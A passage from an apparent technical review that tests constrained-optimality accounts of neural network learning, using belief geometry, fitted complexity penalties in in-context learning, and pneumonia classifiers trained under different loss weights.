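This is the best evidence in the paper that a known limit shapes the representation, because the data stayed the same while the number of heads changed. But Piotrowski and colleagues explain only why one head has difficulty. They don't derive the best compromise it could reach, so they have no exact prediction for the one-head network. Their argument also assumes that the same linear map works at every position, but one head could in principle reverse its value vectors at alternate positions, and the feed-forward block could then undo the reversal.

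A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, so it can update a belief step by step and doesn't need the sum. If we trained one on Mess3 with $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, its summary could give state C a probability of 0.106 after A, A, A and 0.154 after A, A, B. By contrast, the attention stage of a transformer should give 0.086 in both cases.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on the same four processes, including Mess3. The recurrent networks included LSTMs, which use adjustable gates to control what they remember. Three of the processes cannot be generated by any model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states, though a few numbers still summarise everything about the past that matters for prediction.

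All the architectures learned the expected geometry. For the transformers and LSTMs, the angles between belief states in the recovered geometry matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 on the three main processes. A rival model based on only the last three tokens fitted much worse, with an $R^2$ between 0.36 and 0.88. Untrained networks didn't show the geometry.

Riechers and colleagues conclude that belief geometry doesn't depend on the architecture. Their evidence supports this for these small tasks, although they used only one random seed. But agreement on the unconstrained optimum can't reveal the effects of different limits. Their main comparison also combined the activations from all layers, which could hide differences in how each architecture reached the result. When they examined layers separately for one process, the early layers fitted less well in both the transformer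 and the LSTM, so a poor fit before the final layer isn't specific to attention. The theorist has to predict the shape of this misfit, which Riechers and colleagues didn't derive separately for each architecture.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report much larger differences in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Besides transformers and LSTMs, they tested Mamba, a recurrent design whose updates depend more flexibly on the input, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have neither attention nor recurrence. The networks had three tasks: learning a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs and outputs, tracking a hidden Markov model with new probabilities in every sequence, and recalling the item that went with a given cue. For the first two tasks, the table shows the average gap, in bits, between a network's uncertainty and that of an ideal observer.

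| Network | Pairing | Hidden Markov model | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs through changes of state, and retrieving items by content. They credit the transformer with all three, Mamba with the first two, the LSTM with the first and the MLP with none. But they infer these abilities largely from the results the abilities are meant to explain, so their explanation resembles the trivial one in which the feasible set contains only what the learner did. Riechers and colleagues trained LSTMs that did carry beliefs through changes of state, although the processes they were trained on had fixed probabilities.

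Some of the comparisons are hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report a second error for the transformer on the hidden Markov task, 0.000075 bits, and say it differs from the one in the table because the table used a smaller model. Yet the two models have almost the same number of parameters, about 2.7 million, and whether the transformer beats Mamba depends on which one is used. They also describe the MLP both as seeing the whole context and as processing each position separately. For the pairing task, they state that inputs never repeat but report results for repeated inputs. If inputs never repeated, a network that ignored the context and gave every output equal probability would be off by only 1.11 bits, less than the MLP's 1.85.

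The evidence for the LSTM's failure on the hidden Markov task is stronger, because its error varied little across five training runs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may depend on their training method. Attributing it to the architecture would require showing that the smallest error an LSTM of that size could achieve is close to 0.41 bits.

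## What is tested when the cost of complexity is fitted to the network?

A neural network may learn a worse predictor than the best one a theorist can work out for its training data. A constrained-optimality account can explain this by adding a penalty for complexity that outweighs the best predictor's advantage. But the network's design doesn't specify this penalty. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) gives the most explicit account of this kind for transformers, and it sets the penalty by fitting it to the networks' behaviour.

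### A network that stops following the optimum

The puzzle comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and up to 16 noisy examples. In the regression experiments described earlier, every sequence had new coefficients. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed number of coefficient lists, called tasks, before training and used one for each training sequence.

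A network must have learned the training tasks to reach the lowest possible loss. The best predictor uses the examples to estimate each task's probability, then averages the tasks weighted by those probabilities. Ridge regression, which allows for any coefficients, does worse than this predictor on the training tasks and better on new ones.

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the best predictor for their training data. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Just below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences moved the network away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer, even though a lower training loss was available.

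Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first is that the networks needed more training, but training a smaller network for four times as long left its threshold unchanged, at between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. The second is that a network stores each task only roughly. To test this, they built a predictor that stored blurred versions of the tasks, and set the amount of blur, a free parameter, to the value that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor on new tasks, so the explanation failed even with the most favourable amount of blur.

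### Memorising and generalising

The simplest of Wurgaft and colleagues' three settings uses urns. Each urn contains several types of ball in its own proportions, and each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. If there are only two types of ball, drawing from an urn is equivalent to flipping a coin.

Suppose the training data come from just two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The memorising predictor forecasts the average of these two probabilities, weighting each by how likely its coin was to produce the tosses seen so far. The generalising predictor starts by treating every bias as equally likely, so it makes the same forecasts as the earlier coin predictor with complete memory.

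After eight heads and two tails, the memorising predictor gives heads a probability of 0.60 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.75. The memorising predictor's forecast is better if the coin came from the training set. But if it is a new coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the memorising predictor's forecast will never rise above 0.60, however many heads come up.

The other two settings are regression and a task in which the network labels noisy items. In all three, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks memorised and those trained on many tasks generalised. With an intermediate number, a network often generalised first and memorised later. Memorising gives a lower training loss, so the account has to explain why a network ever generalises.

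### Putting a price on complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors, $M$ (memorising) and $G$ (generalising). With $N$ training steps and $D$ tasks, they write the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising as

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The network's forecast should then be

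$$\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

$\Delta L(D)$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss on the training tasks. An ideal learner's evidence for memorising would grow in proportion to $N$. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of training time, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume the evidence grows as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

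Their derivation of this term needs an extra assumption. They divide the total loss that a network sheds in $N$ steps, which grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, by the average loss of a predictor. If they divided by each predictor's own loss instead, multiplying by that loss would cancel the division, and both predictors would receive the same evidence. The formula works only if $\gamma$ is the same for both predictors, and they also keep it the same for every number of tasks.

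The second term is the penalty for complexity. The complexities of the two predictors, $K_M$ and $K_G$, are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement them. Nobody can compute these lengths, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them. They wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any data it needed with four standard programs, and used the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorising predictor's file must include a table of every task, so it grows with $D$.

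The initial odds against memorising depend heavily on $\beta$, as an example with invented file sizes shows. Suppose the generalising file takes 4,000 bits and the memorising file takes 4,000 plus 200 for each urn, or 7,200 bits for 16 urns. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds are $2^{3200}$ to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.3, they are only 5 to 1. With 256 urns and $\beta$ still at 0.3, they are about 22,000 to 1.

Early in training there is little evidence, so the cheaper predictor wins. The evidence keeps growing while the price stays fixed, so memorising eventually becomes worthwhile. Training time thus has the same role as the stakes did for the coin predictor that paid for memory. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

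$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks increases the complexity penalty on memorising and reduces its advantage. With enough tasks, the network would switch to memorising only after more training than anyone is likely to run, which could explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found.

### How good is the fit?

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of tasks and saved checkpoints, or copies of the weights, during training. They call the results for one combination of width, context length and task dimension a map. Each map covers 11 training runs. They fitted the three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the networks' forecasts at 80% of the points on a map and held out the rest for validation.

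Across 72 maps, the account predicted the networks' outputs with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Its weight on memorising also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a separate measure of how close each network was to the two predictors. The account uses only three parameters per map, whereas an earlier method by Park and colleagues fits a separate weight at every point, which would take more than 900 parameters on many of these maps.

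The scores are still weaker evidence for the fitted complexity penalty than they seem. The theorist calculates $M$ and $G$ from the known training data, so the fitted formula supplies only the weight between them at each checkpoint. When there are many tasks, $M$ and $G$ give similar forecasts, so almost any weight would score about equally well.

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the account penalised complexity far too heavily, and without $\alpha$, it predicted that networks would memorise much too soon. These tests don't compare the formula with a different one of similar flexibility. The memorising file grows by a roughly constant amount per task, so a simple count of tasks might work nearly as well as the file's compressed size. The good fit therefore supports a penalty that rises with the number of tasks, but gives little reason to think that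 program length determines it.

### Predictions that no parameter value can change

The account is falsifiable, because some of its predictions hold whatever the fitted values, provided that $\gamma$ is positive and $\alpha$ is below 1.

| Prediction | Fitted numbers it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One weight between $M$ and $G$ applies to every sequence | None | Good fit after early training |
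| The weight on memorising rises throughout training | None | Supported, including with many tasks |
| The weight eventually approaches 1 | None | Some runs levelled off early |
| The time to memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Supported, but the last two switches deviated |

The first prediction is quite restrictive because it requires a network to use the same weight for every sequence. If a network trained on the two coins forecasts 0.65 after eight heads and two tails, it must give memorising a weight of two-thirds. After three tails, the memorising forecast is 0.24 and the generalising one is 0.20, so with that weight the network must forecast 0.23. A network that changed the weight as it read each sequence would violate the prediction.

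The formula also restricts the rate of change. Within a run, the log-odds must rise in a straight line when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and the slope must be proportional to $\Delta L(D)$, which the theorist can calculate without looking at the network. If memorising reduces the loss by twice as much with 16 tasks as with 64, the line for 16 tasks must be twice as steep. A formula that merely let the weight rise over time would not predict this ratio.

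The second prediction led to a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, who had found that networks above their threshold kept approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained regression networks on 256 and 512 tasks and found that they approached ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time, but approached the memorising predictor faster. This is consistent with the earlier measurement, but it challenges the conclusion that such a network would never turn towards memorising. The challenge is limited because these networks had a different design and far fewer tasks than the 16,384 or more at the earlier threshold.

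The third prediction failed in ordinary training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), some networks levelled off well before they fully memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues suggested that a network needs a gradually falling learning rate to reach the predictor the account favours. Lowering the rate gradually helped in some runs. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to rise to its peak but not when it took 5,000, and training for longer could bring the plateau back. They acknowledge that their assumptions don't allow for this deviation.

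Faster-than-linear growth in the time to memorisation is less risky than it sounds. Suppose that the table of tasks makes up most of the memorising file and that the loss advantage shrinks as $D^{-\delta}$. The switch time then grows as

$$D^{(\beta+\delta)/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is faster than linear only if $\beta+\delta$ exceeds $1-\alpha$. With a constant advantage, $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$, it would grow only as $D^{0.6}$. So the formula allows either result, and the fitted numbers decide between them.

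The observation still counts against the simpler explanation that a network must see each task a fixed number of times to memorise it. If that were so, doubling the number of tasks would exactly double the time needed, but Wurgaft and colleagues observed faster growth in the urn setting. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, two million with 256 and ten million with 512. The last two switches they observed departed from the predicted curve, as progress towards memorising slowed. They attribute this to the falling learning rate losing its effect over long training.

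### Adjustments outside the three parameters

The theorist has more freedom than $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ alone provide. Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the start of training, when no mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. This is reasonable, since an untrained network neither memorises nor generalises. But they chose the cut-off by judgement after looking at the networks, and used a stricter one for regression than for the other tasks. Leaving out the start also removes part of the period in which the penalty on complexity should matter most.

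In three classification conditions, the networks memorised small numbers of items although this hardly lowered their loss. The account could explain this only if memorising was much simpler than generalising, but the compressed files for the two were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising file by five in those conditions, and the account then fitted well. They report the change openly and call it a limitation of their complexity measure, but the multiplier is another free parameter, and they added it because a prediction had failed.

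The file sizes also depend on what the theorist leaves out. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use, because it would add the same amount to both files. But that amount cancels only if $\beta$ is 1. Adding a million bits to both files in the earlier example reduces the initial odds against memorising 16 urns from 5 to 1 to about 1.04 to 1. Raising $\beta$ to 0.52 would restore the 5 to 1, but the odds against memorising 256 urns would then be more than 100 billion to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. The fitted $\beta$ therefore depends on what the theorist leaves out as well as on the network.

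Program length may also be a poor measure of what is difficult for a transformer. Ridge regression takes a few lines of Python because the library can invert a matrix, whereas a layer of linear attention can't divide. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between the two kinds of complexity, and they describe this as a crucial limitation.

### Measuring complexity instead of fitting it

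In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimate complexity from the trained weights. Their measure, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, is roughly the number of parameters a solution really depends on. They estimate it by making small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rises. If many such changes barely raise the loss, $\lambda$ is low.

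Their formula comes from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ samples, the log-odds in favour of memorising are approximately

$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\ln n,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the loss that memorising saves and $\Delta\lambda$ is its additional complexity. The formula has no exponents to fit. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 50, for example, the switch comes at about 54,500 samples. Doubling the additional complexity moves it to about 116,700, or 2.1 times as many. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the price would make the switch take four times as long. An independent measurement of complexity could therefore distinguish between the two accounts.

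Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorising, and those trained on at least 362 ended up close to ridge regression. Networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it.

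The explanation of this detour requires memorising to be more complex than ridge regression for these numbers of tasks. As required, the estimated complexity of memorising, $\lambda$, rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. This is better evidence than a fitted cost of complexity, because the estimates could have shown memorising to be less complex.

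Two results fit less well. The estimated complexity of memorising stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues think may mean that the networks had not fully memorised the tasks. Their formula also implies that every network should eventually memorise, yet those trained on many tasks kept using ridge regression. The researchers consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility during training, among other reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

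They also cannot measure the complexity of memorising above the threshold, because no network there memorised. An experimenter could try to estimate it by training a network to copy the memorising predictor's forecasts directly. If the network succeeded, its weights would provide the estimate, and limited capacity could no longer explain why the original network generalised.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a preference for simplicity. Their argument uses prequential coding, which compresses a sequence by predicting each item from the ones before it. An item to which the predictor gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the total is

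$$\sum_i -\log_2 p(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}).$$

Language models also minimise this loss in training. A model that is simple relative to the data can be learned from a few items, so the later items take few bits to encode. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training on this loss jointly minimises the errors and the complexity of the model that the network infers from its context.

That is a different complexity from the one Wurgaft and colleagues need. For ten tosses with six heads and four tails, the memorising predictor for the two training coins uses 10.7 bits and the generalising predictor uses 11.2. On average over the training tasks, memorising always gives the shorter code because it minimises the training loss, so code length alone can't explain why a network would generalise. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description must also include the learning algorithm,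 which would be longer if it contained a table of tasks. But the training loss doesn't include that extra length, so the argument doesn't supply the complexity penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted.

Prequential coding may still be a better way to measure complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the description length of a trained model. The total code length covers the data and the final model, so a theorist can separate the two. Unlike the size of a Python file, the result depends on the architecture and the training method. For a particular transformer, a theorist could estimate the complexity of both predictors this way and put the estimates into the formula before looking at which predictor the transformer learns from its usual data.

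### Turning the width pattern into a test

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward block, with settings that included 32, 256 and 512. They knew these widths exactly, but width is not a term in their formula and affects its predictions only through $\beta$, which they refitted for each width. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks may penalise complexity less.

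This only describes the results, because the account would also have fitted the opposite pattern by letting $\beta$ rise. Fitting $\beta$ this way is like estimating a person's capacity separately for every task. The regularity is still useful because a theorist can extrapolate it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 0.40 at a width of 32 and 0.30 at 256. If $\beta$ declines exponentially with width, it is 0.216 at 512. In the example with 256 urns, the complexity penalty for memorising would then be about a third of what it was at a width of 256. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and neither $\alpha$ nor $\gamma$ changes with width, the wider network should switch to memorising in about a tenth of the training time that the network of width 256 needs. A theorist could publish that prediction before anyone trained the wider network. If the switch instead took half as long as at a width of 256,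 the extrapolation would be wrong, and refitting $\beta$ to the new network could not count as a success.

The theorist would also have to fix $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ in advance, either by holding them constant or by extrapolating them from the narrow networks. A second test would apply the same $\beta$ to a different task. If $\beta$ reflects how much a network of a given width penalises complexity, the value fitted to the urn task should also work for regression. The theorist could also try to derive $\beta$ from measured storage capacity, although no one has shown how to convert bits per parameter into $\beta$.

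The extrapolation could easily fail. When Raventós and colleagues widened their smaller network, its threshold moved to a larger number of tasks, as expected if the penalty on complexity falls with width, but widening their larger network did not move the threshold. They varied the width of the whole network, not just the feed-forward block, so the results are not directly comparable. But if the effect of width also levels off in the urn networks, a curve fitted to the narrow ones will predict that the wide ones memorise sooner than they do.

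## Has fixed-capacity optimality been rejected for a real network?

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx rejected fixed-capacity optimality for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, though by a small margin. They trained one network design under three different incentives. Judged by two of those incentives, networks trained under a different incentive did better than the networks trained under the incentive being used to judge them. A fixed capacity limit can't explain this, because the networks shared a design, so whatever one learned was within the capacity of the others.

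### One design, three incentives

The design was CheXNeXt, a network for detecting chest diseases that Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2018. It has 121 layers and gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The data set contains 112,120 frontal X-rays, and its computer-generated labels mark about 1.3% of them as pneumonia.

The experimenters varied only the training loss. For an image with score $a$, the loss was

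$$-\beta\ln a\ \text{ if the image shows pneumonia},\qquad -(1-\beta)\ln(1-a)\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

The weight $\beta$ was set to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. At 0.99, which is close to the value in an earlier version of the classifier, an error on a pneumonia image counts 99 times as much as an equally large error on any other image. The network's starting weights, the division of the images and the stopping rules were the same for all three values.

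Training is partly random, so one network can beat another by luck. To reduce the role of luck, Caplin and colleagues trained about 400 networks for each weight (their appendix says 480). They then gave each image the average score from 96 networks that had not trained on it.

### Did the scores suit the incentives?

They first checked for loss calibration, which is the earlier condition on blanket replacements applied to scores. For this loss, the condition determines the score exactly. When the information in the score implies a probability $\gamma$ of pneumonia, the best score is

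$$a=\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta\gamma+(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}.$$

An X-ray with a 5% chance of showing pneumonia should therefore get very different scores under the different weights:

| Weight on pneumonia | Best score at a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. The points lay close to the predicted curve for every weight. The networks could have failed this check, since large image classifiers are often overconfident, but early stopping and averaging probably helped them pass.

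The check was a visual comparison on a logarithmic scale, without a formal test. It shows that the scores responded to the weights roughly as they should, but it could miss small errors.

### One set of networks served every objective best

The next step was to compare what the networks had learned. Caplin and colleagues reversed the formula to turn each score into a probability, then calculated the best score for that probability under each of the three objectives. This gave the average loss for every combination:

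| Objective | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Weight of 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Weight of 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Under capacity-constrained learning, the networks trained for each objective must have the lowest loss in that objective's row. They do only in the first row. In the other two, the networks trained at 0.7 had the lowest loss.

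Caplin and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the table. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they rejected capacity-constrained learning with p = 0.001. Resampling images doesn't account for random variation between training runs, although averaging 96 networks reduces it.

The violations are small. Using the networks trained at 0.7 would reduce the loss by 0.09% under the 0.9 objective and by 0.36% under the 0.99 objective. But even a very good classifier would still have much of this loss, so a more useful comparison is with how much the networks reduced the loss by using the X-rays. Under the 0.99 objective, a predictor that gave every image the same score would have a loss of about 0.0154. The networks trained for that objective reduced this by 0.0017, and the reduction was about 3% larger for those trained at 0.7.

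A small calibration error could produce a gap of this size. If the networks trained at 0.99 gave odds 15% too high on every image, their loss would be about 0.00005 higher than necessary, which is the whole gap. A 15% error would be hard to see on a logarithmic graph. If such an error explains the gap, these networks extracted as much information as the others but converted it into slightly wrong scores. They would still have missed the constrained optimum, but not for the reason the test is meant to detect.

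### Why the better solution was within reach

When people in an experiment appear to violate fixed-capacity optimality, a defender can reply that they may have cared more about finishing early than about the prize, or that a larger prize may have enlarged the feasible set. Both replies are weaker for a classifier, because the experimenters wrote its objective into the training program, and changing the weight on pneumonia in that objective doesn't add layers to the network.

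We can also show that the better solution was available to the architecture, whereas in people this has to be inferred from behaviour. The formula for the best score becomes simpler when we write it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of pneumonia divided by the probability of no pneumonia:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}+\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Changing the weight shifts the log-odds of every image by the same amount. A weight of 0.7 adds 0.85 and a weight of 0.99 adds 4.60, so converting scores from a weight of 0.7 to 0.99 means adding 3.75.

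A classifier like this one calculates the log-odds in its last step by adding an adjustable number, called the output bias, to a weighted sum of its final activations. Raising the output bias of a network trained at 0.7 by 3.75 therefore makes it suited to the 0.99 objective. The new network has the same depth, width, precision and number of operations, and all its other weights are unchanged. If it has a lower loss on that objective than a network trained at 0.99, the architecture can't be the reason the second network did worse.

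This argument applies to single networks, but the published losses come from scores averaged over many networks. Converting the average to a new objective gives a different result from converting each network's score before averaging. Suppose two networks trained at 0.7 score an image 0.02 and 0.20. Their average, 0.11, becomes 0.84 when converted to the 0.99 objective. Raising each network's output bias instead gives 0.46 and 0.91, which average 0.69. There may be no single network that can reproduce the converted average, so strictly speaking, the experiment rejects optimality only for the whole procedure of training many networks and averaging their scores. That procedure could have done better by training at 0.7 and converting the average afterwards, which takes one extra line of code.

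### The same failure in single networks

A later experiment largely removes the problem of averaging. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of optimizing for an objective that gives one class 99 times the weight of any other. They either trained the network with those weights, or trained it with equal weights and adjusted the scores afterwards, which again only requires adding a constant to one of the network's outputs. They ran each method five times and measured each run's loss separately under the weighted objective.

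| Class with the extra weight | Trained with the weights | Adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats, among 10 classes of picture | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 |

The figures are averages over the five runs, each taken at the point in training when that run did best on the test images, which inflates the results of both methods. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted networks beat the best of the five trained with the weights. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 252 comparisons. The picture classifiers were transformers, so the failure isn't specific to the design of the X-ray network.

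For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower with the adjustment, compared with a difference of 0.36% in the first experiment. The tasks differed, since the later networks had to distinguish several diseases, but averaging 96 networks may also have hidden much of the damage that heavy weighting does to each network.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the loss's reward for learning how probable each class is from its reward for choosing the right score given that probability. Extra weight on a class encourages the right scores but can reduce the reward for learning the probabilities. With a weight ratio of 99 to 1, the best score is 0.990 when the chance of pneumonia is 50% and 0.999 when it is 90%, so a network that can't distinguish these cases loses little.

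This explanation is less convincing for a rare disease. Most X-rays have a low chance of showing pneumonia, and the weights have the opposite effect at low probabilities. The best weighted score is 0.50 at a 1% chance and 0.67 at a 2% chance, while the best unweighted scores differ by only 0.01. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive at extreme probabilities. They also made the two losses equal for a predictor that knows only how common each class is, so differences in the overall size of the loss are unlikely to explain the result.

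Another possibility is that heavy weighting makes training depend on too few images. In the first experiment, each network trained on roughly 78,000 images, and about 1,000 of them showed pneumonia. Those 1,000 carry 3% of the total weight when $\beta$ is 0.7 and 56% when it is 0.99. A network trained at 0.99 is therefore more likely to learn accidental features of a small group of patients.

Autor and colleagues discuss a similar idea from regression theory, where unweighted estimates are often more precise. They object that this idea would also predict that unweighted training does better without any adjustment, whereas the unadjusted scores did worse than weighted training. But unadjusted scores are wrong for the weighted objective however well the network has learned. For example, an X-ray that should score 0.84 gets 0.05. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how precisely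 each network estimated the probabilities.

If the cause is a shortage of pneumonia images, the theorist might add the amount of training data to the list of limits. Training at 0.99 would still not be optimal, because the networks trained at 0.7 used the same images.

### Do pseudo-costs explain the result?

Costly learning might still explain why the networks trained at 0.99 did worse, provided that no exchange of information between objectives lowers the total loss. None does, so costly learning passes this test. The exchange between the weights of 0.7 and 0.9 comes closest. It lowers the loss by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵ under the 0.9 objective but raises it by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵ under the 0.7 objective, a net increase of 0.019 × 10⁻⁵. Every other exchange raises the total by more than 5 × 10⁻⁵.

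Caplin and colleagues therefore could not reject costly learning. They call the test powerful because any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three objectives would have failed. Costly learning holds only for the assignment with the lowest total loss of the six possible, so the test could have failed, but a random assignment would still pass one time in six. The second-best assignment, which swaps the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9, has almost the same total loss as the best.

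Only 53% of the resampled data sets satisfied the condition, as we would expect when the estimate lies almost on the boundary between passing and failing. The experiment is compatible with costly learning but provides very little support for it.

The same differences determine how far apart the pseudo-costs must be. The pseudo-cost of information from the networks trained at 0.7 must be between 2.529 and 2.548 units higher than for those trained at 0.9, which in turn must be between about 4.5 and 9.9 units higher than for those trained at 0.99. The first range is narrow only because the account nearly failed, so its narrowness is not a sign of precise measurement.

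Nothing in the design corresponds to these costs, because all the networks perform the same calculations on an X-ray, whatever they have learned. The costs come from the losses they are meant to explain, so the just-so complaint about timing applies. The complaint about rival explanations applies too, since a shortage of pneumonia images would also make networks trained at 0.99 do worse. The complaint about flexibility is only partly fair, because no set of costs could have explained five of the six assignments.

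In a 2024 version of their article, Caplin and colleagues suggest checking the inferred costs independently by comparing them with running time, energy use or the number of passes through the data. Training stops when progress on a separate set of images stalls, so networks with different losses may train for different lengths of time. If the networks trained at 0.7 ran longest and those trained at 0.99 stopped soonest, the order of the pseudo-costs would match that of a real cost. This match would not establish whether training stops when further improvement is no longer worth the computation.

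The scale of the loss is a more serious problem. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which network is best, so it doesn't affect the test for a fixed limit, which compares losses only within a row. But the test for costly learning adds losses from different rows. Caplin and colleagues chose weights that sum to one by convention. If they had multiplied the 0.9 loss by 1.01 and obtained the same networks, the exchange with 0.7 would have removed 2.554 units of loss and added 2.548, and costly learning would have failed the test.

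They probably would have obtained the same networks, because they trained with Adam, which divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore has almost no effect. Autor and colleagues likewise say that uniformly larger weights would not restore the incentive to learn, because engineers would offset them with a lower learning rate.

Tripling the 0.99 loss would provide a test that does not depend on such a small margin. A learner with fixed pseudo-costs would then have three times as much to gain from better information. The networks trained at 0.99 did not use the information from 0.9, which would have reduced their loss by 4.463 units. If they still do not use it when the reduction is 13.4 units, its pseudo-cost must be at least 13.4 units higher than that of their own information. The earlier results put this difference at no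 more than 9.9 units, so no fixed pseudo-cost could explain both results. A theorist could reply that the pseudo-cost grows in proportion to the loss, but would have to adopt that rule before seeing the outcome.

### Inferring the objective as well

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion by letting the theorist infer the objective too. They studied five designs of network that sort small pictures into ten classes. For each design, they compared 20 networks trained for 10, 20 and so on up to 200 passes through the data, treating them as 20 decision-makers with different utility functions and a common cost of information. Every design passed the test, by what they call a large margin.

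The networks in each group differed only in how long they had trained, so nobody had given them different objectives. The account also has more adjustable parameters than independent proportions to fit. Each network provides 90 of these proportions (how often it gives each label to each class), or 1,800 for the group. For each network, the theorist can choose 100 utilities and one cost, or 2,020 numbers for the group.

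We can construct an explanation that passes for almost any group of reasonable classifiers. Suppose networks are rewarded only for correct labels, and more accurate networks get a larger reward for each one. Accuracy then rises with the reward, as costly learning requires. This works as long as the most likely true class is the one the network names, whichever label it gives. Unlike in the human experiments, the theorist sets the rewards after seeing the accuracy.

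Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge the trivial cases of a single network and a utility of zero. They also tried a stricter version in which all 20 networks share one utility function but have different weights on the cost of information. The average margin fell from 0.0087 to 0.0004, but every design still passed. The same construction works for this stricter version if the theorist assumes a higher weight for the less accurate networks. Neither version could realistically have rejected optimality for these networks.

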